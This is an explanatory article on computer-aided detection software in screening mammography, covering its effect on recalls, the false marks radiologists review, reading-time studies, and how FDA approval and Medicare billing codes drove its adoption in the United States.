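# Computer-Aided Detection in Screening Mammography: Its Effect on Recalls, Reading Time and Cancer Detection

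## Reading a screening mammogram with and without CAD

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, so that the radiologist looks at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker on 26 June 1998, and competitors followed within a few years. In the mammography literature, "CAD" usually means these systems, which predate deep learning. Radiologists use them mainly in screening, the routine examination of women without symptoms, very few of whom have cancer. Researchers have debated since 1998 whether the second look helps radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss, and how many healthy women it leads them to recall for unnecessary tests.

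### What the radiologist does

According to the American Cancer Society, a screening mammogram normally consists of pictures of each breast from two angles, so the radiologist has four images to read. US facilities reported about 42.8 million mammography procedures of all kinds a year, according to the FDA's *2025 Scorecard Statistics*.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, a practice known as single reading. When CAD arrived, most of these mammograms were on film. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look, one of the early CAD systems, describes a radiologist reading films on a lightbox or motorised film viewer, commonly using a magnifying glass to see subtle features. Radiologists at many facilities read screening films in batches of ten or more.

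The radiologist looks for four signs. A mass is a lump with an outward-curving edge. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium that show up as bright dots, and some shapes and groupings are more worrying than others. Architectural distortion means that the tissue looks pulled out of its usual pattern although no mass is visible. An asymmetry is a patch of dense tissue in one breast with no counterpart in the other. Dense tissue can hide a mass, so a cancer that would be easy to see in one woman may be nearly invisible in another.

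The radiologist then summarizes the reading with a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard vocabulary of the American College of Radiology (ACR). Each category comes with a recommendation. The current version, from the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), is as follows.

| Category | Assessment | What follows | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
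| 0 | Incomplete | Recall for more imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms | Not stated |
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy | From 2% to just under 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy | 95% or more |
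| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proved | Treatment | Not stated |

The most important choice in reading a screening mammogram is between category 0 and categories 1 and 2. Category 0 means that the radiologist has seen something they cannot identify from the four standard images. Researchers who audit screening usually count categories 0, 4 and 5 as positive readings and 1 and 2 as negative. They count category 3 as positive only if the radiologist also asks for an immediate work-up, meaning further tests to identify the finding.

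After a positive reading, the woman is recalled for a diagnostic mammogram, which may include extra views, and often for an ultrasound. Most recalls end there. If the finding still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy), and a few women go on to surgery. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012), a systematic review from Sweden, lists extra visits, needless worry and staff time among the drawbacks of a high recall rate.

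### The second look

CAD enters after the radiologist has finished reading. The regulator and the manufacturers specified this order from the start, and it goes by the name of second-reader use. iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009), written for a later, digital version of Second Look, breaks it into five steps:

1. The radiologist reviews the patient's history and examines the images with the marks switched off.
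2. She makes an initial interpretation, which includes whether the woman needs a work-up.
3. She switches the marks on.
4. She returns to the images and re-examines each marked place.
5. She makes the final decision.

If the software has placed no marks, the radiologist's first decision stands. The routine was clumsier with film. An operator scanned the films, the software analysed the scans, and the machine printed small copies of the images with the marks on them. The printout went into the case folder. After her own reading, the radiologist consulted it and looked again at the corresponding spots on the original films.

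The manual also says that once a radiologist has decided to work up a finding, she must not change that decision because of CAD, even if CAD leaves the finding unmarked. The marks may only point her to further places she had not noticed. A radiologist who follows these instructions can use CAD to add recalls but never to cancel one, so her sensitivity and recall rate can rise but cannot fall. In 2002 the FDA reasoned on this basis that Second Look, used as labelled, would not increase the potential for missed lesions.

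This procedure depends on the radiologist reading the mammogram without CAD before she switches on the marks. Researchers can enforce this order more strictly than a busy clinic does. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a British study, readers first wrote down every abnormality they saw unaided, then opened the marks, and then recorded any additional findings and whether they recommended recall. They had trained for two months on sets of cases in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get used to dismissing marks.

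A radiologist can miss a visible cancer because she doesn't notice it, or because she sees it and judges it harmless. CAD was meant to reduce the first kind of mistake. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for ImageChecker describes the system as helping in "minimizing observational oversights". It does not assess whether a finding is malignant. CAD adds a cancer detection only if the cancer is visible on the images, the radiologist has overlooked it, the software marks it, and the radiologist then agrees that the spot deserves a work-up.

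CAD's other attraction was its price. A computer could check every mammogram a second time without a second radiologist, and from the early 2000s Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid extra for CAD. The FDA's 2002 summary for another system, MammoReader, reproduced on Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* page, states that clinics can use CAD as an alternative to having two radiologists read the same films.

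### Two radiologists instead of one

In much of Europe, two radiologists already read each mammogram, a practice called double reading that Swedish and European guidelines recommend. Azavedo and colleagues cite a gain of 5–17% in cancers detected from double reading. In 2002 the FDA gave a similar figure, a 5–15% gain in sensitivity, but noted that the practice was still not common. Double reading requires twice as many readings from trained breast radiologists, who are scarce, so Europeans also took an interest in CAD. They asked whether one radiologist with CAD does as well as two, whereas Americans asked whether CAD improves the performance of a single radiologist.

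A second radiologist differs from CAD in more than cost. She reads the whole examination afresh and forms her own judgement, whereas CAD marks locations and leaves the first reader, who has just passed over them, to judge each one. She can also compare this year's images with the last ones, or the left breast with the right, and iCAD warns that it did not design SecondLook to mark changes over time or differences between the breasts. Two radiologists can also discuss a case, which second-reader CAD does not allow, and the second can argue against a recall as well as for one. Azavedo and colleagues regard the chance to discuss uncertain cases as essential for keeping down both false positives and missed cancers.

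European programmes also have much lower recall rates. Their guidelines set a ceiling of 5%, and the Swedish average is about 3%. In the English trial to which Azavedo and colleagues gave most weight, double reading had a recall rate of 3.4% and found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women. US radiologists of the same period recalled about three times as many women and found fewer cancers per 1,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of double reading, because the English women were mostly aged 50 to 70 and were screened only every three years, so there were more cancers to find at each visit. Still, CAD in the United States was added to a practice that already recalled many women.

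### A thousand women before CAD

Disputes about CAD concern a few measures, which are easiest to follow in one group of women. The figures below describe seven US facilities between 1998 and 2002, before they adopted CAD. All seven belonged to the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The table scales the original 84,900 screening mammograms to 1,000 and treats each mammogram as one woman.

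| Measure | Meaning | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | Women who receive a breast cancer diagnosis within a year of screening | 5.16 |
| Recall rate | Share of screened women whom the radiologist calls back | 101 (10.1%) |
| False positives | Women without cancer whom the radiologist calls back | About 97 |
| Biopsy rate | Biopsies after screening | 14.7 |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found through a positive mammogram | 4.15 |
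| Interval cancers | Cancers that come to light after a negative mammogram and before the next one | About 1 |
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist read as positive | 4.15 of 5.16 (80.4%) |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist read as negative | About 898 of 995 (90.2%) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive mammograms followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year | 4.15 of 101 (4.1%) |

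Of the 4.15 cancers, 2.98 are invasive and 1.17 are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become invasive. The overall detection rate does not separate the two, although an aid that raised it only by finding more DCIS would be worth less than one that produced the same rise in invasive cancers.

The figure for interval cancers is approximate because the researchers followed every woman for one year, regardless of the date of her next mammogram. Some of those cancers were overlooked, but others may have been invisible on the images or may have grown afterwards, and CAD marks could not have helped radiologists find those.

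Before these facilities adopted CAD, their radiologists recalled about 23 women who did not have cancer for each cancer they found. If each detected cancer accounts for one biopsy, roughly ten other biopsies per 1,000 women found no cancer.

If CAD raised sensitivity by one percentage point, readers would detect 0.05 more cancers among the 5.16 women per 1,000 who have the disease. If it lowered specificity by one point, there would be about ten more false positives among the 995 women without cancer. The second effect is 193 times the size of the first because there are 193 times as many women without cancer as with it. Even an aid that caught every cancer in the table would add only one detected cancer per 1,000 women, while a specificity loss of about a tenth of a point would add one needless recall.

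An aid could exceed that ceiling of one extra cancer per 1,000 by finding cancers that are already visible but would otherwise go undiagnosed for another eighteen months, since the table counts these as no cancer. But the arithmetic barely changes, because two extra cancers per 1,000 would need a loss of only 0.2 percentage points.

CAD could still be worthwhile, because a missed cancer can be fatal, whereas a needless recall usually means some anxious days and another set of images. Screening already accepts 23 needless recalls for each cancer it finds. Whether CAD is worthwhile depends on how many false positives it adds for each additional cancer it detects. If it matched the 5–17% gain that Azavedo and colleagues cite for double reading, it would find between 0.2 and 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 women at these facilities. If specificity fell by one percentage point, there would be between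 14 and 48 more false positives for each additional cancer, a range that includes the existing rate of 23. If it fell by three points, there would be between 42 and 144.

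## The marks CAD makes and the time taken to review them

Radiologists reject nearly all the marks CAD places. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of imaging methods, reports that radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks in an early US study of ImageChecker by Freer and Ulissey. Most marks therefore never affect the patient, but the radiologist still has to look at them.

### From image to mark

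Manufacturers keep their exact algorithms secret, as Azavedo and colleagues note, but the general method is no mystery. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, describe most systems as separating suspicious regions from their background, measuring them and then classifying them. In more detail, the software goes through six steps:

1. It takes in the image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A digital mammography machine produces this grid directly, while a film has to go through a scanner. The software then reduces the noise and sharpens the contrast of small objects.
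2. It searches the grid for candidates, which are spots that stand out from the tissue around them.
3. It measures features of each candidate, such as its size, its shape and its contrast with the background.
4. A classifier turns these measurements into a score for how closely the candidate resembles cancer. The classifier is a formula, often an artificial neural network, that developers have tuned on examples whose diagnosis they know.
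5. The software compares each score with a threshold and discards the candidates that fall below it.
6. It places a mark over each remaining candidate on a reduced copy of the image. ImageChecker uses a triangle for calcifications, an asterisk for a mass and a third symbol for a mass that contains calcifications.

Engineers chose which image features these older systems measured, and the classifier could use only those measurements. A deep-learning system derives its own features from the images.

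*Fuzzy technique for microcalcifications clustering in digital mammograms* points out that if the software misses a calcification at the start, later steps cannot recover it. Developers therefore have good reason to let many candidates through at the second step and rely on the classifier to remove the harmless ones.

The source of the image also affects CAD, because scanned films and digital images differ in contrast and noise. *Association of Microcalcification Clusters with Short-term Invasive Breast Cancer Risk* applies a research algorithm to both and explains that switching between them mainly requires changing the clean-up in the algorithm's first step. Azavedo and colleagues expect CAD to mark digital images more consistently than scanned films.

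### Calcifications and masses

The software handles calcifications and masses separately because they look so different. Calcifications are common, mostly harmless and tiny, between 0.1 and 1 mm across and about 0.3 mm on average. According to *Bayesian Classifier with Simplified Learning Phase for Detecting Microcalcifications in Digital Mammograms*, malignant ones tend to form clusters of irregular shapes and sizes, whereas benign ones tend to be isolated and nearly round. The software therefore has to find individual specks and then work out which belong together. The research algorithm in *Mammography features for early markers of aggressive breast cancer subtypes* groups specks that are less than 4.1 mm apart and counts a group as a cluster if it has at least four specks.

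No such simple rule works for masses. *Methods Used in Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Cancer Detection Using Mammograms*, a review of the algorithms, describes masses by their shape, margin, size, location and contrast. A margin may be hidden, indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating from it). Masses are hard to detect because they resemble normal tissue. Muralidhar and colleagues similarly note that separating a region from its background works well when the contrast is large, as with calcifications, and less well for spiculated masses and architectural distortion, which vary more in appearance.

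The software's sensitivity is the share of cancers it marks, whether or not the radiologist acts on the mark. Azavedo and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 98–99% for cancers that appear as calcifications. For cancers that show other signs, the range is 75–89%, with some results as low as 50%. Only 15–20% of the cancers that screening detects appear as calcifications. Excluding the lowest results, these figures imply that the software marks 78–91% of all cancers detected by screening.

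The cancers that radiologists overlook may also be harder for the software to detect. Muralidhar and colleagues describe a study by Birdwell and colleagues of earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed 115 cancers. ImageChecker marked 30 of the 35 that appeared as calcifications (86%) and 58 of the 80 that appeared as masses (73%).

Ciatto and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, ran CAD on the last negative mammograms of 31 women who later had interval cancers. The software marked the site of the cancer in only about half of them (16), but many interval cancers leave little or nothing to see on the previous mammogram. It marked 10 of the 11 cases that the researchers classed as false negatives.

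CAD usually marks visible cancers that radiologists have overlooked, but it also marks a great deal of healthy tissue.

### Choosing the threshold

No threshold separates all the cancers from all the healthy tissue, because some cancers score lower than some harmless spots. With a lower threshold, the software marks more cancers but also more harmless spots. Developers plot this trade-off as a free-response operating characteristic (FROC) curve, which shows the software's sensitivity against the average number of false marks per image. To draw the curve, they need to know where the cancers are. In *Independent Component Analysis to Detect Clustered Microcalcification Breast Cancers*, for example, a mark counts as true if it overlaps a cancer outlined in a reference database and false otherwise.

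The trade-off between sensitivity and false marks depends on the thresholds set for calcifications and masses. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the British reading study, used thresholds at which the software marked about 98% of calcifications and 85% of masses. At those settings it placed an average of 1.0 false calcification marks and 1.5 false mass marks on each set of four films, so it made more false marks for masses while finding a smaller share of them. Muralidhar and colleagues report a sensitivity of 67–89% for masses across clinical studies of commercial systems, with 0.40 to 0.74 false marks per image. This amounts to 1.6 to 3.0 false marks per standard set of four images, not counting calcification marks.

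Making CAD software more sensitive can add far more false marks than correct ones. About five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. If a lower threshold raised the software's sensitivity from 80% to 90% but added one false mark to every second examination, the software would mark an average of 0.5 more cancers and 500 more healthy spots per 1,000 women. The radiologist would already have seen some of the newly marked cancers.

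Manufacturers still had a reason to favour sensitivity, since a false mark may take only a few seconds to review. One US cancer centre ran ImageChecker at the manufacturer's default settings between 2011 and 2014. These were labelled "balanced sensitivity" for masses and "increased sensitivity" for calcifications.

Muralidhar and colleagues acknowledge that the number of false marks is a problem but argue that radiologists usually recognise them quickly and easily and dismiss them without harm to the patient. In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks, which supports the claim about dismissal. Whether the review is quick enough depends on the number of marks and the time each one takes.

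### False marks per 1,000 women

Estimates of the number of marks are fairly consistent. Azavedo and colleagues give an average of two false marks per examination, and Muralidhar and colleagues cite a study that found 1.80 per woman on normal digital mammograms. The British thresholds produced 2.5. Ciatto and colleagues counted 340 marks on 120 cases, or 2.8 each, though about a quarter of their cases were interval cancers. Cole and colleagues tested two commercial systems and, according to Health Imaging, found an average of 0.78 marks per image, or 3.1 for four images. Half of those cases had cancer, so more of the marks than usual would have been true.

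At two to four marks per examination, the software would make 2,000 to 4,000 marks per 1,000 women. At the seven US facilities described earlier, 5.16 women per 1,000 had cancer. If the software marked between 78% and 91% of those cancers, four or five women would have a true mark, and nearly all the other marks would be false.

The radiologist has found most of those four or five cancers before she switches on the marks, so CAD adds fewer. The gains in the more favourable studies are below the ceiling of about one per 1,000 women worked out earlier. Freer and Ulissey found 19.5% more cancers with CAD, which would be 0.8 per 1,000 women at these facilities. An evidence review reported in the Spokane Journal of Business article *Software for mammography could help find more cancer* estimated the gain at 50 cancers per 100,000 women, or 0.5 per 1,000. On these estimates, radiologists would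 have to consider between 2,500 and 8,000 false marks for each additional cancer.

Other published ratios are quite different because they count something else. Azavedo and colleagues give 400 false marks for each true mark, but their true marks include those on cancers the radiologist has already found, so the ratio is a poor guide to the work needed to find one more. It is consistent with the usual number of marks, since two false marks per woman and five marked cancers per 1,000 women give a ratio of 400. With four false marks per woman and four marked cancers per 1,000 women, the ratio would be 1,000.

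A 2007 press release from the US National Institutes of Health, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms*, gives a much higher figure of about 2,000 false marks for a radiologist to consider for every real cancer that CAD marks. It describes a large cohort study led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. Taken literally, the figure is the same kind of ratio as the 400 reported by Azavedo and colleagues. But with four or five marked cancers per 1,000 women, the software would have to place at least eight false marks on each examination to reach 2,000, far more than any of the studies above found.

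The figure makes more sense if it excludes cancers that the radiologist found unaided. CAD would then mark about one overlooked cancer per 1,000 women, and two false marks per woman would give a ratio of 2,000. This is a guess, because the press release does not show the calculation, but the figure is best read as an estimate of false marks per overlooked cancer that CAD marks. The ratio of false marks to additional cancers found can be higher still, because the radiologist may reject the mark on an overlooked cancer.

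The number of marks varies considerably between women. At the US cancer centre, 22% of mammograms had no marks and a quarter had four or more, with a maximum of 17. Triangles and asterisks were about equally common, at 1.37 and 1.39 per examination, even though calcifications account for less than about a fifth of the cancers that screening finds. In the study by Ciatto and colleagues, 82% of cancer-free cases had at least one mark. The radiologist therefore has marks to go back to in roughly four examinations out of five, and they are almost always harmless.

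### Timing the second look

The developers of ImageChecker suggested in 1999 that reviewing the marks would not slow radiologists down. Tchou and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography*. They recorded the time and the decision, first without CAD and then with it, as five radiologists read 267 digital screening mammograms in ordinary clinical work.

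The radiologists took an average of 118 seconds to read a mammogram without CAD, and then another 23 seconds (19% more) to review the CAD images. Each marked cluster of calcifications added 3.2 seconds and each marked mass added 7.3 seconds, which suggests that masses are harder than calcifications for radiologists to dismiss and for software to detect.

Reviewing the CAD marks took the radiologists about 102 minutes in total and led to five additional findings, or about 20 minutes per finding. These findings may not all have been cancers. CAD also raised the radiologists' confidence in 38 cases and lowered it in 21, but confidence is a weak measure of benefit because a radiologist can be more confident and still be wrong.

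These are careful measurements, but the radiologists knew someone was timing them, and they had to record their decision before turning to the marks. Both conditions could have made them more thorough than on a busy day, when they might glance at the marks or ignore them.

In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) suspected from their experience at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center that radiologists selectively disregard CAD marks when there are many of them. If so, reading time should not keep rising with the number of marks.

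The study tested the idea on records of past clinical work, so it could not have influenced anyone's behaviour. The hospital's system stored the time when a radiologist signed each report, and the study treated the interval between one signature and the next as the reading time. To limit the effect of interruptions, which would inflate that interval, it used only weekend sessions, when radiologists usually read alone and could go home as soon as they finished, and it excluded each reader's unusually long times. This left 1,832 mammograms and ten radiologists, with a median of 12.5 years of experience after residency.

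They then fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of the reading time. It included the number of marks, the number of images, the BI-RADS category and the density of the breast, and it let the effect of marks differ from one radiologist to another. The coefficient for marks was 0.0426. Because the model uses logarithms, this translates into a percentage: e^0.0426 is 1.0435, so each additional mark lengthened the median reading by 4.35% for a typical reader. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.80% to 5.92%. If *t*₀ is the median time for a mammogram without marks, the time with *m* marks is

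*t* = *t*₀ × 1.0435^*m*

A mammogram that takes 120 seconds to read without marks would take 125 seconds with one mark and 131 with two. The formula gives 184 seconds for ten marks, but few mammograms had that many and the estimate is less reliable there. Each additional image lengthened the reading by 8.71%, about twice as much as each mark did.

Their suspicion was wrong. They also tested whether the effect of marks changed as the number grew, as it would if radiologists began skipping them, and found no significant change. An earlier analysis of the same data found no link between marks and reading time, but it tested each radiologist separately and lacked the statistical power to detect one.

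Another possible explanation for the result is that mammograms with many marks are harder to read. Tchou and colleagues found evidence of this, because their radiologists took longer over such mammograms even during the first reading, before they had seen any marks. Schwartz and colleagues could not separate the time spent on the first reading from the time spent on the second look, and they concede that they cannot be certain the extra time was spent reviewing the marks. Their adjustments for density, BI-RADS category and number of images may not account for everything that makes a mammogram hard to read.

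Still, the two studies agree closely on the time per mark. 4.35% of a two-minute reading is 5.2 seconds, and Tchou and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for calcifications and 7.3 seconds for masses. The studies have different weaknesses, observation in one and imprecise timing in the other, so their agreement makes it more likely that radiologists do look at most marks.

Some of the extra reading time does not depend on the number of marks. If the mammograms in the 2010 study had as many marks as those in Texas, the marks would account for about 14 or 15 of the 23 seconds. The remaining eight or nine would be the time needed to bring up the CAD images and look them over. Removing false marks would not save that time. The Texas study could not measure it because radiologists there had CAD for every mammogram.

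### A study that found a saving

By contrast, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, found that CAD shortened average reading time. They gave 100 mammograms to seven breast specialists and 13 residents (doctors training in radiology) at hospitals in South Korea. With CAD, the specialists' average time for the whole set fell from 111.6 to 94.3 minutes, and the residents' fell from 135.5 to 109.8 minutes. Individual results varied widely. Among the specialists, the change ranged from a 30% decrease to a 29% increase.

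In second-reader use, CAD should not save time unless readers shorten the first reading, for instance by looking at the marks early and searching the rest of the image less carefully. Jung and colleagues do not describe requiring an unaided reading first. They suggest that experience with CAD and a lecture before the test let readers discard false marks without spending time on them. That might explain why CAD added no time, but not why readers finished 17 to 26 minutes sooner.

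The reading times are also hard to interpret. Each reader went through the 100 cases twice, at least a week apart. In each round some cases came with CAD and others without, and the second round reversed the assignment. This is a sensible way to compare accuracy, but the researchers timed whole rounds, so it is not clear how they arrived at separate times for reading with and without CAD.

The cases also differed from those in routine screening. Thirty of the 100 had cancer and another 30 had a benign mass or benign calcifications, so a mark was far more likely than usual to fall on a real abnormality that the reader had to classify. In routine screening, a reader sees hundreds of false marks for each true one.

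CAD did not significantly change the accuracy of either group. Sensitivity rose by about three percentage points in both, while specificity rose slightly among the specialists and fell from 73.3% to 69.6% among the residents. With only 30 cancers, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its finding on time deserves less weight than those of the two US studies, which measured ordinary clinical reading. Jung and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sohns and colleagues in which CAD significantly lengthened reading, and another in which CAD showed marks only when readers asked for them and reading took about the same time with it as without.

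### Hours per 1,000 examinations

A few seconds per woman add up because so many women are screened. The table converts each study's results into hours. For Schwartz and colleagues, it compares a mammogram that has 2.8 marks, the average, with one that has none, which is assumed to take 120 seconds to read.

| Study | Readers | Mammograms | Change per examination | Change per 1,000 examinations |
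|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tchou and colleagues | 5 radiologists | 267 from routine screening | 23 seconds more | 6.4 hours more |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 10 radiologists | 1,832 from routine screening | 15 seconds more | 4.2 hours more |
| Jung and colleagues | 7 specialists | 100 test cases | 10 seconds less | 2.9 hours less |
| Jung and colleagues | 13 residents | 100 test cases | 15 seconds less | 4.3 hours less |

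The best estimate of the time CAD adds is probably the 6.4 hours per 1,000 examinations from Tchou and colleagues, who timed the second look separately and included the time to open the CAD images. Without CAD, their radiologists would need 32.8 hours for 1,000 examinations. According to Azavedo and colleagues, a Swedish screening centre usually examines more than 20,000 women a year. At 23 seconds each, CAD would add 128 hours of radiologist time a year for 20,000 women, or 16 eight-hour days. These figures exclude the time for further tests on women recalled because of a CAD mark.

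Whether reviewing the marks adds or saves time depends on what CAD replaces. For an American radiologist who reads alone, the review is all extra work. A European programme that might replace one of its two readers with CAD could save time, since a second radiologist who also needed 118 seconds would take five times as long as the review. But the saving almost disappears if the readers are fast. In a British study by Khoo and colleagues, readers took 25 seconds per case without CAD and 45 seconds with it, so reviewing the marks took 20 seconds, nearly as long as a second reading would have.

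All of these numbers come from small groups of readers, and each of the times Tchou and colleagues measured varied significantly between radiologists. The large US cohort studies, with hundreds of thousands of mammograms, recorded recalls, biopsies and cancers but did not time the readings. It is therefore impossible to tell how long their radiologists spent on the marks, or whether those who spent longer found more cancers.

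## How FDA approval and Medicare payment spread CAD

Radiologists could buy ImageChecker from the summer of 1998, but in 2001 they used CAD on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. By 2008 they used it on 74% of screening mammograms for women in Medicare. FDA approval made sales possible, but most came after Medicare began paying an extra fee for CAD.

### The evidence for approval

R2 Technology, a California company, set out in 1993 to sell CAD technology from the University of Chicago. It applied to the FDA on 16 December 1997 and received approval about six months later, for use with scanned films only. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), R2's research suggested that radiologists overlook as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker detects up to 85% of those overlooked. Oncology News International's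 *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists' detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88 with the device.

If radiologists find 88 of every 100 cancers with CAD instead of 80, they recover eight of the 20 they would have missed. That is 40%, less than half of R2's figure of 85%. The gap makes sense if the 85% refers to overlooked cancers that the software marks, and the rise from 80 to 88 refers to cancers that radiologists find.

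Overlooked cancers can be identified only after a later diagnosis, so researchers who want to count CAD marks on them have to go back to earlier mammograms. In *Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography* (2001), Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues started with 1,083 consecutive cancers detected by screening at several centres. They obtained earlier mammograms for 427 of these, and in 286 cases the cancer was visible in retrospect. After a blinded review of the 286, they counted 115 as missed.

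The blinded review matters because a cancer is much easier to see once somebody has pointed to it. The review excluded 60% of the cancers that had seemed visible in hindsight, leaving 115. ImageChecker marked 88 of these, or 77%, counting calcifications and masses together. Warren Burhenne and colleagues had reported the same percentage from this collection in 2000.

R2 used evidence of this kind to support a claim on its label, which the FDA had to approve. beudamed's *P970058 S007*, a copy of an FDA record, dates a new efficacy statement to 16 May 2000. The statement said that for every 100,000 cancers detected by screening, ImageChecker could lead to the early detection of 30,500 more. This was still the approved claim when Congress voted for Medicare payment that December. In February 2002 the FDA approved a more modest claim, reproduced in beudamed's *P970058 S012*, that ImageChecker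 could lead to earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers found by screening in women who had also had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

The 95% confidence interval for the new figure, 19.4% to 27.4%, matches the interval for 100 cancers out of 427, so the claim probably comes from the same 427 earlier mammograms. If so, R2's updated software had marked about 100 of the 115 missed cancers.

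The revision also corrected the misleading word "additional," which suggested that nobody would otherwise have found these cancers. Screening had eventually detected every cancer in the collection, so CAD might have given these women a diagnosis one screening round earlier.

### Marking a missed cancer and acting on the mark

Even the revised figure is a maximum. The researchers ran the software on old mammograms, and no radiologist had to decide whether to recall anyone because of a mark. If *a* is the share of marked missed cancers for which a radiologist would order a recall, the share of cancers detected earlier is

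23.4% × *a*

The claim on the label is calculated as if radiologists acted on all of these marks (*a* = 1). If they acted on half, the share would be 11.7%, and if they acted on one in five, it would be 4.7%.

*a* is likely to be well below 1. Every case in a collection of missed cancers contains a cancer to find, but in routine screening the same mark appears among thousands of false ones. Radiologists who reject nearly all marks will reject some correct ones, especially on spots they had already judged harmless.

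Mammograms from women with cancer alone also cannot show how many healthy women radiologists would recall because of CAD. That requires a separate study. According to Innolitics, the evidence for MammoReader, a rival system, included both kinds of study. On earlier mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, the software detected lesions that warranted action in 23% of cases, an average of 14 months before diagnosis. Ten radiologists then read 300 screening examinations, half of the readings with CAD and half without. With CAD, they recalled 18.1% of the women, nearly twice the rate at the seven BCSC facilities before CAD. Radiologists who recall this many women in a test may respond differently to CAD marks in the clinic.

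Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, co-authored the study of 115 missed cancers. In 1998 he told Diagnostic Imaging that the product was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". He wondered whether radiologists would pay the list price of $179,500 plus the running costs. At the time Medicare paid them the same for a mammogram with or without CAD.

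### Medicare's fee

The Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000 changed how Medicare paid for screening mammograms. According to the *Hospital Manual* (2002) of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, section 104 of the Act replaced a fixed ceiling on these payments with payment under the physician fee schedule, Medicare's price list for individual services. It also provided for payment for new mammography technologies.

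Under CMS's first, temporary arrangement, practices could bill a film mammogram with computer analysis as a single service from April 2001, using the code G0203. For hospital outpatient departments, CMS (2004) gives a ceiling of $57.28 for the technical part of this service, which covers everything except the radiologist's interpretation. The ceiling for an ordinary mammogram was $47.08, so CAD raised it by $10.20.

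The lasting arrangement was an add-on code, 76085, which took effect on 1 January 2002, or three months later for hospitals under Medicare's outpatient payment system. A practice could bill it only with a screening mammogram. The patient owed no deductible, only coinsurance, usually 20% of the fee.

Private insurers use the same set of billing codes as Medicare. The radiology news site AuntMinnie (2001) reported that R2 expected the new code to make supplementary payment easier to obtain. The company employed a director of managed care reimbursement and planned a website to answer customers' billing questions within 24 hours.

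Medicare's fee for CAD rose to $19.13 on 1 March 2003, with $3.31 for the radiologist and $15.82 for the technical part, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). This added 22% to the basic payment for a screening mammogram, which Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, puts at $85.65 in 2003. AuntMinnie gives the 2002 fee as $17.14, but this looks like a misprint for $17.74. The 2002 components, $3.26 for the radiologist and $14.48 for the technical part, add up to $17.74, and the stated 7.8% rise to $19.13 also matches that figure.

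The first add-on code described CAD as the "digitization of film radiographic images", because the systems then on sale worked from film. Nafziger writes that Medicare paid only for CAD on film in 2003, but CMS billing charts show that practices could combine the code with a digital screening mammogram from April of that year. AuntMinnie's *R2 gets FDA okay for ImageChecker DM* (2003) reported that in September the FDA cleared a single R2 unit for both film and digital images. CMS's *HCPCS and Diagnosis Codes for Mammography Services* shows that a new code, 76083, replaced the old one in January 2004 and covered CAD "with or without" the scanning of film. A practice that switched to digital mammography could therefore keep its CAD fee. The code became 77052 in 2007, and by 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 for it.

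### Congress's role

CMS normally decides which services Medicare covers, but Congress decided first on CAD. Fenton and colleagues examined why in a 2010 study in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, they thought manufacturers had lobbied Congress because the companies considered Medicare coverage critical to early sales. Women named breast cancer as a top health concern, and members of Congress may have feared that voters would accuse them of denying women an advance in screening. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no body of its own to review the medical evidence.

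The lobbying for a similar payment is better documented. In 2000, manufacturers of digital mammography machines wanted Medicare to pay more for digital images than for film. The Center for Public Integrity's *Unproven for older women, digital mammography saps Medicare dollars* describes how General Electric demonstrated its machine to E. Clay Shaw, a senior member of the House committee responsible for Medicare. Shaw introduced two bills for a higher digital fee, and his proposal eventually passed as part of a budget measure. He accepted $5,000 from General Electric's political action committee in that election cycle but denied that donations had influenced him. This episode makes Fenton's account of CAD plausible, since Congress was considering both technologies in the same year, but does not prove it.

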